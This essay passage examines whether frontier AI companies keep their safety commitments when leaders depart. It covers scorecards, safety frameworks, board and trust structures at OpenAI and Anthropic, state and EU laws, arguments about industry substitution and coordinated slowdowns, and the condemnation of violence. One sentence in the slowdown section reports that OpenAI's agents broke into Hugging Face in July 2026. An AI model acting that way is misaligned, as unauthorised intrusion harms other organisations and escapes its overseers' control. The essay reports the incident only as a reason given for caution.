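Wang and colleagues counted evidence published up to the end of 2024. By then Sutskever, Leike, Brundage and Weng had all left OpenAI, and the company still had the highest score. This is weak evidence that OpenAI kept its promises without them, because the scores would barely have changed even if their departures had done serious damage.

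One indicator measures whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams. If OpenAI had lost that point after dissolving the Superalignment team, its score would have fallen only to 80 percent. The researchers used only information released by the companies themselves, not press reports, so Kahn's article about the missing computing power couldn't count. The 20 percent pledge was not one of the White House commitments in any case.

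A score of 0 can also be misleading, because companies promised to publish proof only in the commitment on public reporting, and some have good reasons to keep their security measures secret. A company's score could fall when the person who writes its public safety documents leaves, even if its testing stays the same. The score could also stay the same while testing gets worse, if the person who leaves is the one who insists on longer tests.

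The scoring was still worthwhile because it replaced vague impressions with evidence others can check. To study departures, researchers would need to repeat it every few months and record whether and how thoroughly companies followed each practice. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish reports on how they have met their commitments and make clear whether they would have acted the same way without having made them. Researchers can likewise ask whether a company would have acted the same way without its safety leader.

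A safety leader's influence on private decisions is the hardest thing to measure. A head of safety might persuade an executive to drop a risky product before anyone writes a plan for it, or get an extra week of testing by threatening to resign, and neither would appear in a system card.

A company could record some of a safety leader's influence by keeping a dated log of each request for more testing or a later launch, and who decided it. An auditor could then compare how often the company agreed before and after the leader left. But a new head of safety might make fewer requests, either because the models had fewer problems or because executives had made it clear that they would refuse. The auditor would have to ask the staff which it was.

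## Rules and governing bodies meant to outlast a leader

A log of refused requests might show that a new head of safety had less influence than the last one, but it wouldn't increase that influence. To stay careful under any leader, a company needs rules that a new chief executive can't easily override, or people with power over the chief executive. The table gives rough answers to four questions about six such arrangements, starting with the weakest.

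| Device | What does it bind? | Who can change it? | Who would notice a breach? | Would it hold under a chief executive who disliked it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A leader's promise | The leader who made it | That leader | Whoever was counting on it | No |
| A published safety framework | The company, as far as the wording goes | Usually management, sometimes with the board | Staff, and outsiders who compare versions | Only until the next revision |
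| A named safety officer | Decisions that need the officer's approval | The chief executive or the board | The officer | Only if the officer is hard to dismiss |
| A board committee | Management | The board | The committee, if staff keep it informed | Yes, if the board backs it |
| A trust or foundation that picks directors | The board | Depends on its founding documents | Directors, usually later than staff | Yes, if its directors are willing to dismiss the chief executive |
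| A legal duty | The company, whoever runs it | Legislators | Regulators and whistleblowers | Yes, as far as the law reaches |

### Promises and published frameworks

A successor can truthfully say they never made the old leader's promises. Even while the leader stays, outsiders may have no way to check whether those promises are being kept. OpenAI gave its Superalignment team less computing power than it had pledged, and this became public only because people who knew about it talked to a journalist.

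A published safety framework belongs to the company, so employees can quote it to a new chief executive. How much it protects depends on what it commits the company to do. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) studied these commitments in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* for SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management. In ratings published that December, they scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores.

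Anthropic came first with 34 percent, and Cohere, which builds models for businesses, came last with 8 percent. The right-hand column below shows what a company would score if it matched the best of its peers on every criterion.

| Area | Median company | Best of all peers combined |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
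| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The gap is widest in governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. It should also be the easiest to close, because although nobody yet knows how to measure some of the risks from AI, banks have had risk officers and internal auditors for decades. Yet seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero.

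Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development, and didn't make clear who has the final decision or a veto. Depending on how cautious or reckless they are, a new chief executive could treat "may consider pausing" as close to an instruction or continue development after little deliberation.

The scores describe documents, not conduct, and Anthropic's is out of date because the company dropped its unconditional promise to pause two months later.

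### A safety officer with an agency's protections

Stelling and colleagues found that only Anthropic described a post like a chief risk officer in detail, and gave the company 75 percent on that criterion. The post, which Anthropic calls the Responsible Scaling Officer, passed from one co-founder to another in 2024, so the handover didn't test how much authority the post gives to someone who isn't a founder.

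A chief executive who can appoint a safety officer can usually replace them. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, suggests borrowing a remedy from independent agencies, which are public bodies that a president can't fully control. The Federal Reserve, which sets American interest rates, is a good example, because a president might want a booming economy before an election even if it did lasting damage. Its governors serve 14-year terms that end at different times, and a president can dismiss them only for cause, such as misconduct. The Fed funds itself with interest on government securities, so it doesn't need money from Congress.

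In 2024, OpenAI's chief executive appointed the members of the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews the risks of new models. The membership changed every year, and OpenAI's framework didn't protect members from dismissal. The board oversaw the chief executive, but it relied on the people he chose to tell it about dangers. Caputo wanted the board to approve the members and protect them from dismissal. He also wanted OpenAI to set aside money for their work that didn't depend on the company's growth.

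Suppose a head of safety has a five-year term, and only the board can end it early, and must give its reasons in writing. A new chief executive who wanted faster releases would have to persuade the head of safety, persuade the board to end the term, or wait for it to expire.

But a Fed governor's protection comes from Congress, which a president can't dismiss. A safety officer would depend on the company's board, and three of OpenAI's directors lost their seats after trying to remove the chief executive. Even a statute may not protect an official. In 2025 President Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission, another of Caputo's examples, without citing any of the causes for removal listed in the law. Job protection would also keep a careless head of safety in the post for five years.

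### OpenAI's committee and foundation

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can overrule the chief executive. In October 2025, the company turned its business into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. As part of that change, it signed a memorandum with California's attorney general. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) explains that the memorandum lets the committee require changes to safety procedures and halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. OpenAI can't quietly rewrite these powers because the agreement is with a state official.

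The committee sits within the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the business. The foundation owns 26 percent of the business but can appoint and remove all its directors, so its formal control doesn't depend on how many of OpenAI's founders remain. If Altman left, directors chosen by the foundation would pick the next chief executive. Under OpenAI's framework, that person, or someone designated instead, would decide whether a model is safe enough to release, while the Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations.

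If Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, left next, the committee would keep its powers but lose an AI safety expert who serves only on the foundation's board. Many of the foundation's other directors also sit on the business's board. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for people in both roles, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the foundation's board in September 2026. Like Kolter, he has no vote on the business's board, which he attends only as an observer.

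A chief executive who disliked the committee couldn't abolish it but might be able to withhold information from it. The staff who see test results work for management, and the committee can't halt a release over a problem it hasn't heard about. The ChatGPT launch showed that the power to dismiss a chief executive doesn't keep directors informed, so the committee's stronger powers will help only if it also has better information.

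### Anthropic's trust and its founders' company

Anthropic, which listed its shares on November 19, 2026, divides control of its board between a trust and its founders. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has places for five trustees with no financial stake in the company, and it elects four of the seven directors. The founders' company, Founder LLC, holds a single share with 50.1 percent of the vote, which lets it decide almost everything else that shareholders vote on, including the other three board seats. Dario and Daniela Amodei were to fill two of those three seats, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*.

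Anthropic's filing says the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). Their main power is to choose directors, who can dismiss the chief executive. Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, but it's unclear whether management must defer to the board before releasing a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he didn't think he had seen any explicit requirement that management defer.

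The trust can lose its board majority without a rule change. When the LessWrong writer loops described the board in October (*Anthropic's corporate structure*, 2026), one of the trust's four seats had been empty since May. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders. Under the rules at that time, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest.

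Trustees are also less secure than Fed governors. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so a trustee who upset the others could be gone within a year. The founders helped select the first trustees, which could have made the trust more faithful to Anthropic's mission or less independent of its leaders. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that one trustee, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left in August 2026 to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. A waiting period before trustees could work for Anthropic would reduce doubts about whether the prospect of a job influences them, though Cuéllar's move doesn't show that it influenced him.

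The four trustees in October were a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, an astrophysicist and former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke. Mowshowitz (2026) thinks in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. People with these backgrounds may be very good at choosing directors and asking awkward questions, but will probably need someone else to tell them when a model is dangerous.

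Mowshowitz also concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees other than the co-founders will receive a special class of shares, which Anthropic says can vote only on "certain limited matters". If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's founders and staff would have a formal way to win a dispute with the trust and wouldn't have to threaten to leave, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023.

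### If Anthropic's founders leave one by one

A majority of the founders in Founder LLC decides how its share votes. Any four of the seven can therefore direct it (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If they can't reach a majority, the share's votes split in the same proportions as those of ordinary shareholders. The share disappears once Founder LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The table assumes that everyone votes and that nobody replaces a departing founder.

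| Founders remaining | Founders needed to direct the 50.1% | Possible deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | None |
| 6 | 4 | 3–3 |
| 5 | 3 | None |
| 4 | 3 | 2–2 |
| 3 | 2 | None |
| 2 or fewer, for 90 days | The share disappears | Not applicable |

The founders' control becomes more concentrated before it ends. After the first founder retires, four people are still needed to direct the vote, but three can now block a decision and leave it to the ordinary shareholders. After the fourth retires, two people can control most shareholder votes at a company that investors were expected to value at about $1.5 trillion.

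The fifth retirement would be a much bigger change. Each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares. Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, about 5 percent of the company, into a fund for public benefit, so each founder must own about 1.4 percent. Once the special share disappeared, the last two founders would go from controlling just over half the votes to owning about 3 percent of the company. If they had kept their pledge to give away 80 percent of their shares, they would own about 0.6 percent. (Their share of the votes would be somewhat higher, because some of Anthropic's shares don't carry votes.)

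Ordinary shareholders would then decide who filled the founders' three seats. They still couldn't take over the board, because the trust's share has no expiry date and the trust would keep electing the other four directors. The board would also switch to three-year terms, with about a third of the directors up for election at a time, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* So shareholders might need up to three years to replace even the directors they elect.

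Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from that point. In Weber's terms, Anthropic has written down in advance when part of its founders' authority should pass to an office. By then the trustees might have had years of practice at independent judgment, or they might have spent those years approving what the founders wanted. Outsiders would find it hard to tell which unless the trustees and founders had disagreed.

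Real departures could be less orderly than the table suggests. A founder who leaves their job at Anthropic might not leave Founder LLC at the same time. Dina (2026) reports in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that the founders can also name confidential, ranked successors. If those successors can take over a founder's vote, control could pass partly to people whose names the public doesn't know. Long service doesn't earn a vote, either. Mann has been at Anthropic since it began in 2021, and people often call him a co-founder, but he has no say over the share.

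All these rules determine who governs Anthropic, but they don't set how long its testers have to test a model. They would keep a hostile investor from taking over and let the trust's directors replace a reckless chief executive. Whether the directors would do so depends on what they know and how much they care about it.

### Google DeepMind and xAI

Google DeepMind has no trust or foundation of its own. Its founders spent years asking Google for a more independent legal structure, but The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had turned them down. If Demis Hassabis left, Google would choose the next head and could revise the laboratory's safety framework. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold about half the votes at its parent company, Alphabet, through shares that carry ten votes each. After Hassabis, the laboratory's safety testing would therefore depend largely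 on what Alphabet's leaders wanted.

One person, Elon Musk, controls xAI. The Jerusalem Post observes that SpaceX's 2026 public offering concentrated power in his hands, while Anthropic's plan spreads power among seven founders. xAI was once a public benefit corporation but had given up that status by May 2024. Hardly anyone seems to have noticed until CNBC reported the change in August 2025, which suggests that the status had done little to restrain the company.

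### What the law requires of any leader

California, New York and the European Union have adopted laws for companies that train the most capable models. These laws apply whoever leads the company, and a chief executive can't repeal them. In the EU, a company can show that it complies with the AI Act by signing a code of practice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the whole code, and xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security.

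| Law | Main duties | Status in late 2026 | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; justify important changes within 30 days; report serious incidents; protect whistleblowers | Took effect on January 1, 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report serious incidents within 72 hours | Signed in December 2025; due to take effect on January 1, 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
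| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Assess and reduce serious risks; give regulators a safety framework; assign responsibility for risk throughout the company | Duties began in August 2025; the Act allows fines from August 2026 | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 makes a company's voluntary framework legally binding, but the company still writes it. A chief executive who dislikes a test can legally drop it only by removing it from the framework and publishing the new version with a justification. The law lists subjects that a framework must cover but doesn't set a minimum standard for the tests.

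California's fines are also small for companies of this size. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz, so it took in $1 million about every eight minutes. At that pace, the largest possible EU fine would be about $2 billion. Stelling and colleagues write that it was unclear in 2025 what would count as a violation of a company's own framework under the California law. Frequent use of phrases like "as appropriate" would make a framework especially hard to violate.

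SB 53's whistleblower rules may do more for continuity than its fines. Large companies must give staff an anonymous way to report serious dangers, and must share those reports with their officers and directors at least every quarter. A board could therefore receive information that the chief executive would rather keep from it. Signatories to the EU's code must decide who oversees serious risks, who manages them and who checks the work. If a head of safety leaves, the company has to give those responsibilities to someone else.

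A public benefit corporation's duty to serve the public is weaker than it sounds. Directors must balance the public purpose against shareholders' interests, which leaves them a lot of discretion, and in Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only shareholders can sue them for getting the balance wrong. Anthropic warned investors in its filing that its decisions might conflict with their financial interests. The duty and the warning give a chief executive some protection for delaying a profitable model out of caution, but neither requires a delay.

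### Amending the rules or ignoring them

People who control a company can amend many of the rules they dislike and may ignore the rest. OpenAI and Anthropic have both loosened their frameworks, and OpenAI's board dismissed Altman but couldn't keep him out. Written structures might therefore last only as long as powerful people find them convenient.

Defenders of written rules can reply that having to amend them in public discourages changes, because employees, customers and critics can see the new wording and ask why it changed. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, one of its founders had to defend the decision in a national magazine. A leader who had only made private assurances could have changed course without explaining anything. But Anthropic made the change despite the scrutiny, so publicity by itself is a weak restraint.

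Publicity also works only if people can see what has changed and why. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. If a company doesn't keep a log of its changes, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update from a weakened commitment. California's 30-day rule should help with this.

Rules are harder to change when someone else has to agree. OpenAI would need the attorney general's consent to remove its committee's power to halt a release, and Anthropic would need several parties' agreement to change its governance. But rules can also be too hard to change. If a company had permanently fixed its safety tests in 2023, it would now be running tests designed for much weaker models. It makes more sense to entrench who can stop a release than to entrench the tests.

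A chief executive who dislikes a safety rule may find it easier to shorten the tests than to change the rule's text. If the framework doesn't specify how long the tests should take, the change needs no announcement. The testers would notice immediately, so whether the rule survives may depend on whether they can tell a director or a regulator without losing their jobs.

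## Whether the industry changes course when one company's leader goes

A change at one company may make little difference to AI development as a whole. Suppose a chief executive cancels a dangerous project, and a rival finishes the same project four months after the company would have. The company has changed course, but the industry has been delayed by only four months. Conversely, a company might carry on as before under a new leader while its rivals speed up, because the old leader had been holding together an agreement to go slower.

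### The substitution argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, want governments to halt development of smarter-than-human AI. In *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, a page on the book's website, they warn policymakers against any plan that needs a chief executive's consent. "Sam Altman doesn't have the power to save the world," they write. If he tried to shut OpenAI down, they expect OpenAI and Microsoft would resist and might replace him. If he succeeded, they argue, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, the Chinese company DeepSeek or someone else would carry on.

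Their argument has three premises:

1. Several companies are trying to build the same thing.
2. If one of them stops, its staff and money can move to the others.
3. Investors can replace a leader who stops.

If all three hold, losing one leader hardly affects what the industry builds. Price thought that leaders matter when they are important to an organization's success and hard to replace. The test is stricter for a whole industry, because the leader must also do a job that nobody at any other company could do.

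Few people dispute that the companies have similar aims, and some of their staff treat this as a reason to continue. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, described its staff as "locked in a race to get there first", according to Fortune (2026). He said they believed no rival would act as responsibly. Every company can use this reasoning, which makes it hard for any to stop.

Companies with the same aim can still differ in how careful they are. If one would test a new system for six months and another for six weeks, it matters which builds it first. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, similarly argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it. The substitution argument is therefore stronger on whether someone will build a technology than on how safe it will be.

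Staff and money can move to other companies. Yudkowsky points out that Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI, has more demand for its chips than it can meet, so other companies would buy any that one company didn't. In 2023, OpenAI's staff threatened to move to Microsoft. But not everyone who leaves a company joins a competitor. Coxon decided to leave the industry, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Those who do join a competitor may need months to rebuild what they had.

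Investors' power to replace a leader varies more. Google can replace the head of Google DeepMind, but Anthropic's investors would have to get past its founders and its trust, and SpaceX's investors past Elon Musk. The argument can hold without this premise, though, because if other companies continue the work, one company stopping for good can only delay it.

Demis Hassabis gave up running Google DeepMind in August 2026, and its chief technology officer, Koray Kavukcuoglu, took over, reporting to Google's chief executive, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Kavukcuoglu wrote that the laboratory would "double down on our Gemini models", its main line of AI systems, in a post quoted in Engadget's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down* (2026).

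The laboratory kept the same aim under its new leader, as the substitution argument predicts, but this was an easy test. Hassabis hadn't tried to stop the work, and he stayed on as chair of the laboratory and became chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet. There is also a selection problem, because the laboratory had other troubles that could affect its pace whoever was in charge. Semafor's *Google DeepMind boss steps down* (2026) reported that a new version of Gemini planned for June was still unreleased and that several prominent executives had left in recent months.

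### How much time one company can buy

A hypothetical example shows what one company can achieve alone. Four companies, A to D, are working toward the same dangerous capability. Without intervention, A would reach it in 12 months, B in 14, C in 15 and D in 24.

| What happens | First to reach the capability | Month | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody slows down | A | 12 | None |
| A stops | B | 14 | 2 months |
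| A stops, and its former staff speed B up by a month | B | 13 | 1 month |
| C stops | A | 12 | None |
| A, B and C agree to wait until month 20 | A, B and C | 20 | 8 months |
| They agree, but A's new leader abandons the agreement at once | A | 12 | None |
| They agree, but C's new leader abandons the agreement at once | C | 15 | 3 months |

A company that stops alone can delay the industry only by its lead over the next company, and C stopping alone would not delay it at all. An agreement can delay the industry much longer, but only until the fastest company outside the agreement arrives. If A, B and C agreed to wait until month 30, D would still arrive in month 24.

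A's leader can gain only two months by stopping alone, but a successor who abandons the agreement can lose eight. One person's departure can therefore matter much more when companies are cooperating than when they are racing. In this example, nobody enforces the agreement. If a law did, A's new leader couldn't simply abandon it.

The example also assumes that B works at the same speed whatever A does. But B might be hurrying because A is just ahead, and might slow down if A stopped. Amodei concedes that a company in the lead speeds up the whole field, so if that company stopped, it might delay the field by somewhat more than the length of its lead.

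Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, estimates that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time well. A company could provide that time alone only if it were about that far ahead of its rivals. Otherwise, they would have to slow down too.

### Leavers who start competitors

A departure can also add a company to the race.

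| New company | Founders who had left another AI company | Started |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dario and Daniela Amodei and several colleagues, from OpenAI | 2021 |
| xAI | Elon Musk, who left OpenAI's board in 2018 | 2023 |
| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever, from OpenAI | 2024 |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Mira Murati, from OpenAI | 2025 |
| Discovery Loop | Jeff Dean and three colleagues, from Google | 2026 |

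Anthropic is the clearest case. Its founders left OpenAI because they wanted to put safety first, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of safeguards research warns of declining company values on departure*, and their company became one of OpenAI's strongest competitors. Karpf (2026) judged in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the AI race by September 2026.

The newer companies are less clear cases. Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence about a month after leaving OpenAI. The company said it wouldn't sell anything until it had built a safe superintelligence, which spares it some commercial pressure, but it is still trying to build the technology. Murati's Thinking Machines hired John Schulman, who had already moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. Two of its co-founders went back to OpenAI in early 2026. Axios reports that Google will invest in Discovery Loop and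 supply its computing, so the company isn't simply a rival to Google.

A departing leader can also take over AI work at an established company. Mustafa Suleyman, who founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Shane Legg, now runs Microsoft AI, according to Gizmodo's *Google DeepMind Boss Demis Hassabis Steps Down From CEO Role*.

A list of founders doesn't show how often departures create competitors, because it leaves out everyone who left and did something else. Jan Leike joined an existing company, and Miles Brundage went to work independently. Few people have the reputation to raise the money for a frontier AI company. If Anthropic's founders had stayed at OpenAI, the investors who backed them might have put the same money into another AI company.

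Another competitor doesn't necessarily make the industry less careful, either. Amodei argues that Anthropic pulls its rivals toward better practices by competing with them for staff. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few recruits do this, the other companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

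Amodei is judging his own company's influence, but the dates fit his account. Anthropic published its safety framework before OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs. Governments were also pressing companies for such commitments at the time, so the later frameworks may have come anyway. Anthropic's founding could have made the industry both faster and more careful, and nobody has measured which effect was larger.

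### The calls to slow down

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed that the AI industry slow down collectively, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the same thing on September 12. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours that day, despite years of feuds. Elon Musk agreed, and Sam Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" (Gupta, 2026, *Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call*).

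A few people changed the public position of a whole industry in one day, which suggests that leaders matter, but the events since June were probably at least as important. Amodei was already in charge of Anthropic in June. He named two things that had convinced him to call for a slower pace: AI had begun to speed up the development of more AI, and in July OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Altman said OpenAI had been discussing the issue for weeks.

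Even so, someone had to go first, since each chief executive might have been willing to slow down only if the others did. Amodei's essay gave them something to agree with publicly. We can't know whether someone else would have done the same a month later.

Coxon had resigned a few days before the essay appeared. He led no company or large team, but Hallas (2026) writes in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Coxon's resignation sparked the new interest in AI reform. If so, a departure can affect the whole industry through what the person says on leaving, even if losing their work has little effect on their old employer. Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated". Amodei didn't list the resignation among his reasons, although it may have affected when he published.

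His plan also shows how little a chief executive can do alone. It has three steps:

- Each company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Amodei expects some of this to need government support because it would be legally difficult for companies to arrange themselves.
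- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Governments moved more slowly than the chief executives. *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (ABC News, 2026) reported in mid-September that neither Trump nor Congress was rushing to act. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding", Amodei only "a start". *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were still asking for strict limits by early December, and that all three did so on the same day.

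Greg Brockman represented OpenAI at the White House while Altman was giving a speech about new products, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact* (2026). So a company can join an agreement without its chief executive present. But Altman was still in charge and could presumably have objected, so his absence doesn't show that OpenAI would have joined under someone else.

Karpf asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all, since Amodei's company is ahead and AI companies face strong commercial incentives. If companies support a slowdown mainly because it suits them, a change of leader may not matter much. A new chief executive would probably keep the commitment only while it was useful, and the old one might have done the same.

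### Evidence from militant alliances

The closest statistical evidence on leaders and cooperation again comes from militant groups. In *Leadership Targeting and Militant Alliance Breakdown*, Blair, Horowitz and Potter (2022) combined data on alliances with data on the capture or killing of leaders, and found that losing a leader made a group's alliances more likely to end, especially if the leader was its founder. They give three reasons: the group becomes less able to act, its allies become afraid, and the group and its allies start to disagree about strategy.

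Only the disagreement about strategy applies easily to AI companies. A large company can still keep its side of an agreement after its chief executive leaves, and a resignation gives rivals no reason to fear for their safety. But a new chief executive may well think that slowing down was a mistake. If the old one co-founded the company and publicly argued for the agreement, rivals might also wonder whether the company would still keep its promise.

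Even that comparison is weak, because the two kinds of cooperation have different purposes. Potter explains in *The Death and Life of Terrorist Networks* that alliances can help hunted groups survive, as when Islamic State's affiliates drew attention away from the main group, so a militant group often has a strong reason to keep its allies. AI companies don't need one another to survive, and under an agreement to slow down, as under a limit on weapons, each could gain by racing ahead while the others waited.

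This difference could make an agreement between AI companies more fragile than a militant alliance, since each company is always tempted to break it. But companies can sign public contracts, let outsiders check what they are doing and ask governments to enforce the rules, while militant groups can do little of this. The study also can't rule out every selection problem, because a government that captures a group's leader may be attacking the group's allies at the same time.

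The finding is therefore a reason to ask whether an agreement depends on the people who made it, but it does not mean the agreement will collapse when one of them leaves. After a change of chief executive, outsiders could check whether the company still admits evaluators and shares reports of serious incidents. If it has stopped, the other companies will have less reason to hold back.

### The attack on Altman's home

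In April 2026 someone attacked Sam Altman's home. Writers who fear that AI could cause human extinction, including Yudkowsky, condemned the attack. They argued that such acts are wrong and wouldn't stop AI development.

Yudkowsky has long warned people not to trust their own reasoning when they conclude that a terrible act would serve a good end. He also thinks violence would fail because other companies would hire the same researchers and buy the same chips. He thinks only a halt that applied everywhere could work, and that this would take laws and an international treaty. Laws rest on force too, but he distinguishes them from private violence because people can learn what a law forbids and avoid punishment by obeying it.

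Others feared that attacks could discredit everyone who worries about AI, give governments an excuse to suppress dissent, and move decisions about AI from public debate into security agencies. Some cited research finding that nonviolent movements succeed more often than violent ones. Much of that research covers campaigns for independence or a change of government, so it may not apply closely to AI, but the argument about replacement doesn't depend on it.

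*Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy*, which appeared before the attack, describes how violence could make AI companies less careful. Frightened leaders might hurry to finish their work. Colleagues might treat an employee who raised concerns as a security threat, and companies might cancel outside audits. A crisis could also promote leaders who are comfortable with secrecy and confrontation over more cautious ones.

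Nobody has tested these predictions on AI companies, but they are plausible. Some of the research on militant groups also suggests that violence against leaders can leave less restrained people in control.

The same article warns that violence could destroy the chance of a US-China agreement, because the Chinese government would refuse to deal with a movement linked to attacks. The two governments had begun a dialogue on AI by late September 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety, and the heads of several leading companies were asking for legal limits. An attack on any of the people involved could make both efforts harder.
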